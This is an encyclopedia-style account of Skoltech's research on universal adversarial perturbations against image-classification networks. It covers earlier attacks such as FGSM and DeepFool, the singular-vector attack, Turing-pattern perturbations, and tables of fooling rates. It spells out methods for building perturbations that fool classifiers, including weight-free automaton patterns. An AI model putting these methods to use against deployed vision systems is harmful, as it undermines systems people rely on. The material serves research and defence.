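# Skoltech research on adversarial examples and universal adversarial perturbations

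## Adversarial examples and universal perturbations before Skoltech's work (2013–2017)

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model answers wrongly. Typically, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph that a neural network labels correctly, and the network then mislabels it even though it looks the same to a person. In most attacks, the attacker has to compute a new pattern for each photograph. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the model's answer on most images when added to them.

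Researchers at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech), a graduate university in Moscow, have worked on adversarial examples and universal perturbations since 2017. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) presented their first and best-known result, a way to build a universal perturbation from 64 images using linear algebra. The existing method needed thousands of images to do as well. That method grew out of three years of research on ordinary adversarial examples, which also supplied most of the vocabulary.

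### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They tested a common assumption in computer vision that imperceptible changes to an image's pixels should not change the answer of a network that is good at recognising objects. They took an image $x$, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network give $x + r$ a chosen wrong label $l$, while keeping every pixel of $x + r$ between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the network's loss for the label $l$, which is low when the network favours $l$. They adjusted the weighting until the network labelled the image as $l$.

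The procedure worked on every image tested, in every network studied. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced one network's accuracy to zero. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size, because accuracy was still 51% under random noise some sixteen times as large, which made the digits hardly readable.

Adversarial examples also fooled networks other than the one they were built on. The success of a perturbation built on one model or task against another is called transfer. In the first test of it, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They built adversarial examples on a network from the first half, enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, and fed the results to a network of the same shape from the second half. That network misclassified 43% of them,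 compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. Without the enlargement, the changes were as small as the method could make them and transfer was weak, with error rates of 5.9% for adversarial examples and 2.4% for random noise.

### Why tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely through the space of images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed something simpler. Take a model that computes a linear score, multiplying each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adding up the results. If an attacker adds $\eta_i$ to each pixel, the score moves by $\sum_i w_i \eta_i$. Now suppose no pixel may move by more than $e$. The attacker does best by moving every pixel the full distance, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative,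 and the score then rises by

$$e \sum_i |w_i|.$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. With $e = 10$ on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and an average absolute weight of 0.001, each value contributes 0.01 on average, and the total shift is 10 × 150,528 × 0.001, or about 1,505. If the attacker raised or lowered each value by 10 at random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 4 (taking all the weights to be equally large). The total shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

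Deep networks are not linear. But Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their designers keep them close to linear, because such networks are easier to train, and that an attack designed for a linear model should therefore hurt them too. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes the network's loss $J$ for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and computes its gradient with respect to the pixels, that is, a list of derivatives showing how the loss responds to each pixel. It keeps only the signs and moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

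$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Backpropagation, the procedure that already computes gradients during training, supplies everything the formula needs in one pass. No search is necessary.

On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 is visible, but people can still read the digits. The method is exact for a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, and it raised that classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

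The linear account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Under this account, networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial examples for a deep network and running them through a linear classifier. When both models misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a much less linear network, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers acknowledged that the linear account leaves some of the shared mistakes unexplained.

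In a purely linear model, the shift $\sum_i w_i \eta_i$ does not depend on the image $x$, so the same perturbation changes every image's score by the same amount. The best perturbation for one image is therefore already close to universal.

As a defence, Goodfellow and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training data. The error rate on fast-gradient examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network remained very confident in its remaining mistakes. The problem persists after a decade of such work. In *A decade of adversarial examples*, Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025) report that new attacks easily break heuristic defences, while provable defences cover only small perturbations and reduce accuracy. Theorists are still studying the cause, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

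### Norms, Jacobians and access

"Small" needs a definition, and the choice shapes the attack. The p-norm of a vector $v$ is

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_i |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$ this is ordinary length. As $p$ grows, the largest entries count for more, and the infinity-norm is the largest entry in absolute value. The limit $e$ in the example above applied to the infinity-norm, so it capped the change to each pixel separately. A 2-norm limit caps the length of the whole perturbation, so an attacker can concentrate much of the change in a few pixels.

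The second tool describes what happens inside a network. A hidden layer, one of the stages between input and answer, turns an image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$. The Jacobian $J(x)$ (no relation to the loss $J$) is the matrix of derivatives that says how this output responds to small changes in the input, with one row for each output value and one column for each pixel value. For a small perturbation $v$,

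$$f(x + v) - f(x) \approx J(x)\,v.$$

To disturb the layer as much as possible, an attacker therefore needs the direction that this matrix stretches most. If both input and output are measured in the 2-norm, that direction is the matrix's leading singular vector, and the matrix stretches it by a factor equal to the largest singular value.

Szegedy and colleagues had already used singular values to bound how much a small change to the input can alter a network's output. They studied AlexNet, a network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of the eight layers that hold weights, they computed the most it can amplify a change, and found factors between 2.75 and 11. Multiplied together, these come to roughly 790,000, leaving aside the network's normalisation layers. The true maximum may be lower, since the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the one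 the next layer stretches most. They stressed that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small ones would rule them out.

The 2013 optimisation method and the fast gradient sign method are both white-box attacks, which require access to the model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can see only the model's outputs. Transfer allows white-box methods to be used in black-box attacks, because an attacker can build a perturbation on their own model and try it on somebody else's.

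### One perturbation for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, were the first to build a perturbation that works across natural images. They asked for a vector $v$ that meets two conditions. Its p-norm must not exceed a limit $\xi$, and adding it must change the predicted label on at least a chosen share of images. That share is the fooling rate. For $m$ images and a classifier $\hat{k}$,

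$$\text{fooling rate} = \frac{\text{number of images with } \hat{k}(x_i + v) \neq \hat{k}(x_i)}{m}.$$

The formula compares the network's labels for the original and perturbed images, without using the true label. If the network labels a cat "dog" and the perturbation changes the label to "cat", the image counts as fooled, even though the network is now right. An image does not count if the perturbation leaves a wrong label unchanged. The fooling rate is therefore not an error rate, though Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues often write "misclassified" when they mean that the label changed.

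Their algorithm starts from $v = 0$ and a set of training images, and runs as follows:

1. Take the next image $x_i$ and add the current $v$. If the label has already changed, skip the image.
2. Otherwise find the smallest extra push that carries $x_i + v$ over the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer switches from one label to another.
3. Add this push to $v$.
4. If $v$ is now too large, project it back to the nearest vector of the allowed size. For an infinity-norm limit of 10, this means cutting every entry above 10 down to 10 and raising every entry below −10 to −10.
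5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on the whole set. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise go through the images again.

Step 2 does most of the work. For it they used an algorithm from the year before, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had designed to find minimal perturbations of single images. With two labels and a linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the boundary is flat, and the shortest way across is the perpendicular:

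$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

Real networks have curved boundaries and many labels, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, finds the distance to the boundary with each rival label, and steps to the nearest boundary. It repeats this from the new point until the label changes. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's 2-norm, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, because the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount and used one $\epsilon$ for the whole dataset.

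Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the universal algorithm on 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten for each class, and tested the results on 50,000 others. With an infinity-norm limit of 10, about 4% of the average image's infinity-norm, they obtained these fooling rates:

| Network under attack | Perturbation built on that network | Perturbation built on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% |
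| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |

How well a perturbation transfers depends on the network it was built on. The one built on VGG-19 fooled every other network on more than half of the images, while one built on GoogLeNet fooled VGG-16 on only 39.2%. These fooling rates can't be converted into error rates. In the DeepFool tests, GoogLeNet mislabelled 31.3% of unaltered validation images. If the GoogLeNet network in this experiment was equally accurate, a fooling rate of 78.9% could mean an error rate anywhere from about 48% to 100%.

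It was surprising that a single pattern could fool a network on so many images. On CaffeNet, under a 2-norm limit of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled 85% of images, while a random vector of the same length fooled 10%. To find out why, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images, which points straight across the decision boundary near that image, and made these directions the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values fell off quickly, so most of the directions lay close to a space of far fewer dimensions than the images have. A random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors fooled nearly 38% of new images. The decision boundaries near different photographs therefore have much in common. This shared subspace is only part of the explanation, because the universal perturbation fooled far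 more images than the random vector drawn from it.

Further training on perturbed images did not remove the weakness. After five extra passes over these images, a new perturbation still fooled VGG-F on 76.2% of images, and after a repeat of this training the rate was 80.0%.

The algorithm needed many images to work well. On GoogLeNet, 500 images gave a fooling rate a little above 30%, which its inventors thought remarkable because that is fewer than one image per class. Khrulkov and Oseledets read the same results as showing that a rate of about 60% takes some 3,000 images. The likely reason is that each update is based on one image and one part of the decision boundary, so it mixes a direction that many images share with much that is specific to that image. No step separates the two, so the shared part dominates only after updates from many images accumulate, and every projection may remove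 some of what earlier images contributed. The algorithm was also slow. DeepFool took about 0.8 seconds per image on GoogLeNet, so one pass over 10,000 images could take more than two hours on the hardware of the time.

### Skoltech and Oseledets's group

Skoltech dates its founding to 25 October 2011, when nine Russian institutions and organisations set it up. Ivan Oseledets, a mathematician who joined in 2013, led its Scientific Computing group, where Valentin Khrulkov was a PhD student. The group specialised in numerical linear algebra for objects too large to write down, especially tensors, which are arrays with more indices than a matrix's two. An array with 100 indices of ten values each has $10^{100}$ entries. *Tensor-Train Decomposition* (Oseledets, 2011) showed how to represent such an array with small matrices. Each index selects one matrix, and the product of the selected matrices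 gives the entry. If 10 by 10 matrices suffice, the whole array takes about 98,000 numbers. Others at Skoltech had already applied the idea to neural networks. *Tensorizing Neural Networks* (Novikov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2015) compressed the weight matrix of one layer by a factor of up to 200,000. Khrulkov and Oseledets looked for universal perturbations in another matrix that is impractical to store, the Jacobian of a hidden layer, which has a column for every pixel value and a row for every output.

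## The singular-vector attack and its reception (2017–2019)

The earlier algorithm for universal perturbations pushes images over decision boundaries one at a time. Khrulkov and Oseledets instead looked for a perturbation that disturbs one hidden layer as much as possible on many images at once. They assumed that a large disturbance there would carry through to the output and change the predicted label. Their method requires the layer's derivatives and some images, but no correct labels.

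### From one image to a batch

Let $J_i(x)$ be the Jacobian of the $i$-th hidden layer's output $f_i(x)$. For a single image, the small perturbation $\varepsilon$ of size $L$ that disturbs this layer most is approximately the solution of

$$\|J_i(x)\,\varepsilon\|_q \to \max, \quad \|\varepsilon\|_p = L.$$

The p-norm limits the change to the image, and the q-norm measures the effect on the layer. For $L = 1$ the solution is the (p,q)-singular vector of $J_i(x)$, and the maximum is the (p,q)-singular value. With $p = q = 2$ these are the ordinary leading singular vector and value. Doubling $\varepsilon$ doubles the effect, so an attacker can solve the problem once and rescale the solution to any size. The earlier algorithm has to run again for each size because its projection step depends on the size limit.

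To make the perturbation universal, Khrulkov and Oseledets summed the effect over a set of images:

$$\sum_{j} \|J_i(x_j)\,\varepsilon\|_q^q \to \max, \quad \|\varepsilon\|_p = L.$$

The q-norm raised to the power $q$ is a sum over entries, so summing it over images gives the same result as stacking the Jacobians into one tall matrix and computing it once for that matrix's output. A universal perturbation is then a singular vector of the stacked matrix. Using every image would take too much computation, so they used a random batch, usually of 64 images, and hypothesised that its solution would be close to the solution for the whole dataset.

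### The power method

The standard way to find a leading singular vector is to multiply a starting vector repeatedly by the matrix and its transpose. Boyd (1974), in *The power method for l^p norms*, extended this to other norms. For a matrix $A$ and a starting vector $v$, one round goes as follows:

1. Compute $Av$.
2. Replace each entry $y$ of the result with $\mathrm{sign}(y)|y|^{q-1}$.
3. Multiply by the transpose $A^\top$.
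4. Replace each entry $z$ with $\mathrm{sign}(z)|z|^{p'-1}$, where $1/p + 1/p' = 1$.
5. Divide by the p-norm, so that the new $v$ has size 1.

Step 3 computes the gradient of $\|Av\|_q^q$ up to a constant factor, and step 4 picks the vector of $p$-norm 1 that has the largest inner product with this gradient. When $p$ is infinite, $p'$ is 1 and step 4 keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries. Every pixel value with a nonzero entry then moves up or down by the full amount, as in the fast gradient sign method.

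A round never lowers $\|Av\|_q$, a result that Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan (2010), in *Approximating Matrix p-norms*, credit to Boyd. But the method can stop short of the best direction. Take $p = \infty$, $q = 2$ and

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the iteration starts from $v = (1, 1)$, the output $Av$ is $(3, 2)$, with squared norm 13. Step 2 changes nothing when $q = 2$. Multiplying by the transpose gives $(9, 4)$, whose signs are $(1, 1)$, so the iteration stays at $(1, 1)$. But the true maximum is 17, at $v = (1, -1)$, where the output is $(-1, 4)$. The iteration reaches this maximum in one round if it starts from $(1, 0)$, but starting from $(1, 0.5)$ leads it to $(1, 1)$ instead.

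With two pixels, one can check both candidates, but an image with 150,528 pixel values has $2^{150{,}527}$ candidates, counting each perturbation and its negative as one. Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan proved that Boyd's method finds the unique best direction for matrices with only positive entries, provided $p$ is at least $q$, but a network's Jacobian generally has entries of both signs. For such matrices, with $p$ infinite and $q$ above 2, they proved that even getting within a constant factor of the maximum is NP-hard. Boyd's method is still the best known, according to *Computing the norm of nonnegative matrices and the log-Sobolev constant* (2020). But the hardness result concerns the worst possible matrices, and an attacker only needs a good direction, which doesn't have to be the best.

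### Multiplying without the matrix

For 64 images and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, the stacked Jacobian has 51,380,224 rows and 150,528 columns. Its roughly 7.7 trillion entries would take up 31 terabytes at four bytes each. The power method uses only the products $Jv$ and $J^\top u$, which the automatic differentiation built into deep-learning software can compute without storing the full matrix.

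The transposed product is the easier one. Multiply the layer's outputs by the entries of $u$ and add them up, which gives a single number, $u \cdot f_i(x)$. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is $J^\top u$. For the other product, take $J^\top u$ as a function of $u$ and form its dot product with $v$:

$$g(u) = (J^\top u) \cdot v = u \cdot (Jv).$$

This is linear in $u$, so its gradient with respect to $u$ is $Jv$. For a batch, the program processes the images one by one, stacking the outputs in the forward direction and summing the results in the transposed direction. The stacked output has 51 million numbers and takes about 0.2 gigabytes.

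The fast gradient sign method is a special case of the singular-vector attack, with a single image and the network's loss in place of the hidden layer. The loss is one number, so the Jacobian has one row, the gradient, and the choice of $q$ makes no difference. With $p = \infty$, the perturbation that changes the loss most is the sign of the gradient. Khrulkov and Oseledets mistakenly give the condition as $p = 1$, but a 1-norm limit would put the whole change into the single pixel value with the largest derivative. One small difference is that a singular vector and its negative are equally good solutions, whereas the fast gradient sign method takes the sign that raises the loss.

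### Tests on ImageNet

Khrulkov and Oseledets tested the attack on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using perturbations with an infinity-norm of 10 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. They set $p = \infty$ and $q = 10$ and built every perturbation from the same 64 images. The best layer they reported for each network gave a fooling rate of 52% on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet50. On VGG-19, the rate ranged from 33% to 60% across four layers, and an attacker would have to test the candidate layers on images beyond the original 64 to find the best one.

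Larger batches hardly raised the fooling rate, and 16 images were enough to reach 56% on VGG-19. This supports the hypothesis that a small batch can represent the whole dataset. With $q = 5$, the rate on VGG-19 levelled off at about 63%.

It is less clear why a moderate $q$ should do best. A larger $q$ gives more weight to the layer's strongest responses, and Khrulkov and Oseledets chose 10 as a smoother substitute for infinity. They suggested that 5 did better because it is smoother still. The layer's geometry may also matter. When $p$ and $q$ are both infinite, the exact solution is the sign pattern of the matrix row with the largest sum of absolute values. Each row corresponds to one output value on one image, and in the VGG-19 layer that worked best, each output depends on a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. The exact solution would therefore fix 768 of the 150,528 pixel values and leave the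 rest arbitrary. A finite $q$ makes other responses count as well, so the pattern has to fill the image. Skoltech researchers later returned to the choice of $q$ in other settings.

The attack was also fast. On one Tesla K80 graphics card, each round took about 0.06 seconds per image, so 30 rounds on 32 images took about a minute and gave a fooling rate of about 60%. The earlier algorithm took about 10 minutes with 128 images on the same hardware and reached roughly 20%.

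That comparison favours the new method because so few images were used. Using 10,000 images to build its perturbation, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had fooled VGG-19 on 77.8% of images under the same limit, while the singular-vector attack levelled off at 63%. Later attacks achieved still higher rates. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025), one of the perturbations built jointly on AlexNet and VGG-16 fooled VGG-16 on 91.4% of images. The singular-vector attack is therefore best seen as a way to get most of the effect from very little data.

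The perturbations also transferred between networks:

| Network under attack | Built on VGG-16 | Built on VGG-19 | Built on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52% | 60% | 39% |
| VGG-19 | 48% | 60% | 38% |
| ResNet50 | 41% | 47% | 44% |

The perturbation built on VGG-19 fooled the other two networks more often than their own perturbations did. Khrulkov and Oseledets thought the patterns might explain this. Patterns from early layers look like dense arrangements of edges and closely resemble published pictures of what activates GoogLeNet's edge-detecting neurons. If all these networks begin by detecting edges, false edges should confuse all of them. Khrulkov told Skoltech (2018) that the noise "acts like a beam of light blinding the network". The evidence for this explanation was mostly visual resemblance, and only later work at Skoltech explained the patterns mathematically.

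The networks often gave their new labels low probabilities. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "mashed potato" with a probability of 94.2% before the attack and "stole" with 21.7% after it. On another image, VGG-19's top probability fell as the perturbation grew, until it roughly equalled the second. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested that the low probabilities might mean the attack moves images away from the decision boundary. But the top two probabilities are equal at a decision boundary, so this image had more likely ended up near one. The top probability also did not always fall. On one image, VGG-16 went from "fountain" at 55.0% to "carousel" at 61.4%.

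In 2018 four Skoltech students, Artyom Gadetsky, Darya Voronkova, Anastasia Fadeeva and Andrei Atanov, repeated Khrulkov and Oseledets's experiments with other pretrained copies of the networks. Their best fooling rates were 56% on VGG-16, 56% on VGG-19 and 47% on ResNet50. These were close enough to the original rates to confirm the main result, although VGG-19 no longer stood out. One perturbation transferred between VGG-16 and ResNet50 reached 62%, more than any perturbation achieved on the network it was built on. Although the replication came from the same institute, it shows that the attack does not depend on one set of weights.

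### Does the singular value measure robustness?

Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested that a network's largest singular values could serve as a measure of its robustness. A layer with a large singular value amplifies some small change strongly, so one might expect its singular vector to fool the network more often. Their figures for four layers allow a check:

| Layer | VGG-16 singular value | VGG-16 fooling rate | VGG-19 singular value | VGG-19 fooling rate |
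|---|---|---|---|---|
| block2_pool | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| block3_conv1 | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| block3_conv2 | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| block3_conv3 | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

Khrulkov and Oseledets acknowledged that the layer with the smallest value in each network gave the best attack. Values and success rates matched no better in ResNet50, where a layer with a value of 139 gave a rate of 34% and the first layer, with a value of 60, gave 44%. In the students' run, the ResNet50 layer with by far the largest value, 669, gave the lowest rate of the four, 29%.

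The case for the measure therefore rests on comparisons between networks. Khrulkov and Oseledets reported that values are generally largest in VGG-19, then VGG-16, then ResNet50, which matches the order of the networks' best fooling rates. The gap between the two VGG networks and ResNet50 is clear, but the order of the VGG networks is uncertain. VGG-16 has the larger value in all four layers listed above, by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, yet its best fooling rate is lower than VGG-19's. Three networks are also very few from which to infer a correlation.

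A more basic problem is that a hidden layer's singular value cannot measure robustness by itself unless something fixes the layer's scale. VGG networks pass on positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, so doubling all the weights and biases of one layer and halving the weights of the next leaves the network's answers the same. This doubles the first layer's singular value but does not change its singular vector or the fooling rate.

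The same difficulty affects the defence that Khrulkov and Oseledets proposed. They suggested adding a penalty to the training loss,

$$\sum_{i \in I} \|J_i(X)\|_q^q,$$

where $X$ is the current training batch and $I$ a set of layers, preferably early ones. Training would then favour networks that amplify small changes less. It could also lower the penalty by shrinking one layer's output and enlarging the next layer's weights, which would leave the network as vulnerable as before. They put off testing the idea to future work, so the paper has no evidence on whether it helps or what it costs in accuracy.

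### Reception

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* described the method in January 2018, a few months after its release, and highlighted how few images it needed. In June 2018, Khrulkov gave a four-minute "spotlight" talk on the method in Salt Lake City at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

The programme of CVPR (2018) lists 3,359 submissions, of which the conference accepted 979, or 29%. It chose 224 of the accepted papers for spotlights and another 70 for longer talks, so the paper was among the roughly 9% of submissions that earned a talk of either kind. Skoltech's news item about the talk stated that the conference accepts only about 6.6% of submissions, but that figure is the share chosen for spotlights.

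Two years later, Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020) introduced a second method that used singular vectors and a batch of 64 images, in *Universalization of any adversarial attack using very few test examples*. They started from an ordinary attack that computes a separate perturbation for each image, such as DeepFool or the fast gradient sign method. They scaled each perturbation to length 1, made these the rows of a matrix, and took its leading singular vector as the universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had analysed a similar matrix to explain why universal perturbations exist, but Kamath and colleagues used theirs to construct one. Their method doesn't require choosing a hidden layer, and because $p = q = 2$, standard algorithms find the true optimum.

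Kamath and colleagues also proved two theorems about their method. Let $M$ be the average of $uu^\top$ over all images, where $u$ is an image's attack direction, and let $\lambda$ be its largest eigenvalue. If all images share one direction, $\lambda$ is 1. Assume too that any perturbation reaching far enough along an image's own attack direction fools the network on that image. Then a vector along the leading eigenvector, $1/\delta$ times as long as the longest individual perturbation, has a fooling rate of at least

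$$(\text{fooling rate of the original attack}) - \frac{1 - \lambda}{1 - \delta^2}.$$

If the original attack fools 95% of images, with $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the bound is about 82%. But the proof allows the vector's sign to differ from image to image. For a single fixed vector, using the better of the two signs, the guarantee is only half as much, about 41%. The bound is also weak unless $\lambda$ is close to 1, and Kamath and colleagues showed that the singular values fall off quickly but did not report $\lambda$ itself.

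Their second theorem shows that if the leading eigenvalue is well separated from the next, the number of images needed for a good estimate of the direction grows with $1/\lambda$ and only logarithmically with the number of pixels. Khrulkov and Oseledets had only hypothesised that a small batch suffices for their objective. The theorem does not cover that objective, but it makes their success with 64 images less surprising.

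In practice the newer method is weaker. Kamath and colleagues call its fooling rates comparable to those of both earlier attacks in their abstract, but acknowledge in the text that Khrulkov and Oseledets's attack is stronger. In their first version they compared the two using the 52%, 60% and 44% from the earlier paper, although the two groups measured perturbation size differently. Kamath and colleagues used the 2-norm and gave an average image length of 450. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 have a length of at most 388, so they had evidently measured images after the usual rescaling for these networks. On that scale, a change of 10 out of 255 in every pixel value has a length of about 67. The nearest size they tested was 64, at which their best rates were 37% on VGG-16, 38% on VGG-19 and 29% on ResNet50. These rates are about 15 to 22 percentage points below those of the singular-vector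 attack, and roughly equal to those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm when it too had only 64 images.

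## Explaining the patterns and certifying robustness (2018–2022)

Khrulkov and Oseledets's perturbations form regular stripes, spots and mazes. While they were presenting the method at CVPR, a stranger told them that these looked like Turing patterns, Oseledets recalled to Skoltech (2021). Two master's students, Nurislam Tursynbek and Maria Sindeeva, and a PhD student, Ilya Vilkoviskiy, later worked with him to explain the patterns. Tursynbek, Vilkoviskiy and colleagues (2020) argued in *Adversarial Turing Patterns from Cellular Automata* that the power method behind the attack approximately follows a rule already known to generate such patterns.

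### Turing patterns on a grid

In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that the stripes and spots on animals could arise from two chemicals that react with each other and diffuse at different speeds. In the standard example, one chemical promotes the production of both, while the other suppresses production and spreads faster. Wherever there is slightly more of the first chemical, its concentration grows, while the second suppresses it in the surrounding area. This produces peaks at a roughly fixed spacing, even if the chemicals start almost evenly mixed.

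In 1984 David Young replaced the chemistry with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same rule. Each cell has the value +1 or −1, and in each round it takes the sign of a weighted sum over its neighbourhood:

$$n_{k+1}(i,j) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{m,l} Y(m,l)\, n_k(i+m,\, j+l)\Big).$$

The weight $Y$ is a positive number for cells within an inner radius and −1 for cells between the inner and outer radii, and the weights add up to zero. Each cell therefore tends to match its near neighbours and, as Wolfram Science describes such rules, to take the opposite of the average colour of cells further away.

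A one-dimensional version shows why the pattern has a preferred width. A cell and its two immediate neighbours have weight 2, and the next three cells on each side have weight −1. If the stripes are three cells wide, a +1 cell in the middle of its stripe gets a sum of 12 and one at the edge gets 4, so every cell keeps its value. If the stripes are one cell wide, each +1 cell gets −4 and each −1 cell gets 4, so every cell flips in every round.

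### The power method as an automaton

With $p = \infty$ and $q = 2$, one round of the power method has almost the same form. It replaces the perturbation $v$ with

$$\mathrm{sign}(J^\top J\, v),$$

where $J$ is the stacked Jacobian. This is an automaton of Young's kind if $J^\top J$ is a convolution, meaning that it computes each pixel's new value from the surrounding pixels with the same weights everywhere in the image.

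Take a first layer made of a convolution $M$ and a ReLU, the step that sets negative values to zero. For an image $x$ the Jacobian is $D(x)M$, where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each output that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Squaring $D(x)$ changes nothing, so each image contributes $M^\top D(x) M$. Now assume that every output is on for the same share $c$ of images. Over $b$ images the sum is then approximately

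$$J^\top J \approx b\,c\,M^\top M.$$

The ReLU contributes only a constant, which does not affect the sign. $M^\top M$ applies one convolution after another, so it is itself a convolution, except near the image's border.

The argument gives the form of Young's rule but not his weights, which have to come from the network. Edge detectors could supply similar weights. The simplest edge detector subtracts each pixel from its neighbour, so its $M^\top M$ has the weights −1, 2 and −1, which are positive in the middle, negative on either side and zero in total.

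In deeper layers, several of these on–off matrices sit between the convolutions, so the averaging needs further assumptions. Tursynbek and colleagues assumed that the on–off states of different layers are independent, and that the correlation between two states in one layer depends on their relative position but not on where they are in the image. Photographs satisfy the second assumption only roughly, since their subject is usually near the middle. Under these assumptions, the average is again a convolution, and it gets wider with every layer, so deeper layers should produce coarser patterns.

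The researchers found this coarsening when they attacked each of the first 15 layers of VGG-19. Changing the batch hardly affected the pattern or the fooling rate, even when all the images were white. This supports the theory well, because a white image puts each filter in the same state at every position, which makes the matrix a convolution without averaging.

However, the theory covers fewer cases than the 2018 attack. When $q$ is not 2, each round raises the layer's response to a power before multiplying by the transpose, so the matrix $J^\top J$ alone no longer describes the round. Khrulkov and Oseledets ran their main tests with $q = 10$ and got their best results with $q$ near 5. The derivation also leaves out pooling layers, which merge neighbouring outputs, and skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it. The attack worked best on a pooling layer in both VGG networks, and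 ResNet50 has skip connections throughout. Even the test on 15 layers of VGG-19 is mostly outside the theory, because that network pools after its second convolution.

The evidence for independence needs some correction. Tursynbek and colleagues compared pairs of layers and counted how often corresponding entries were both on or both off. They took a match rate of 0.5 as the mark of unrelated layers, but this is right only if one of the layers is on half the time. If the layers are on with frequencies $a$ and $b$, independent states match at a rate of $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. Their own averages give these predictions:

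| Layers compared | Share of outputs on | Match rate if independent | Observed match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.65 and 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.43 and 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.36 and 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The data therefore fit independence better than the comparison with 0.5 suggests. The match rate of 0.61 for layers 7 and 8 may only mean that few outputs in those layers are on. Still, the test is weak. Each layer has many channels, one per filter, and the tenth channel of one layer has no special link to the tenth channel of the next. Strong dependence between particular channels could also cancel out in the average.

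### Attacking with waves and stripes

An attacker may not need the network's weights if a simple automaton can produce such patterns. Tursynbek and colleagues generated patterns with an automaton that used a 13 by 13 grid of weights, positive in a central rectangle and negative around it. They limited the patterns to an infinity-norm of 10. Patterns made with random settings fooled three networks on 45% to 53% of 10,000 ImageNet images.

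They then let an evolutionary algorithm tune the automaton, using only the fooling rate on 512 training images. Tuning the rectangle's size and the starting pattern added just 2 to 3 percentage points, but tuning every weight added far more. A variant that also mixes the colour channels gave these fooling rates:

| Pattern | On MobileNetV2 | On VGG-19 | On InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 52.8% | 52.6% | 45.3% |
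| Tuned on MobileNetV2 | 94.8% | 57.9% | 35.0% |
| Tuned on VGG-19 | 73.2% | 77.5% | 43.1% |
| Tuned on InceptionV3 | 63.9% | 64.5% | 53.1% |

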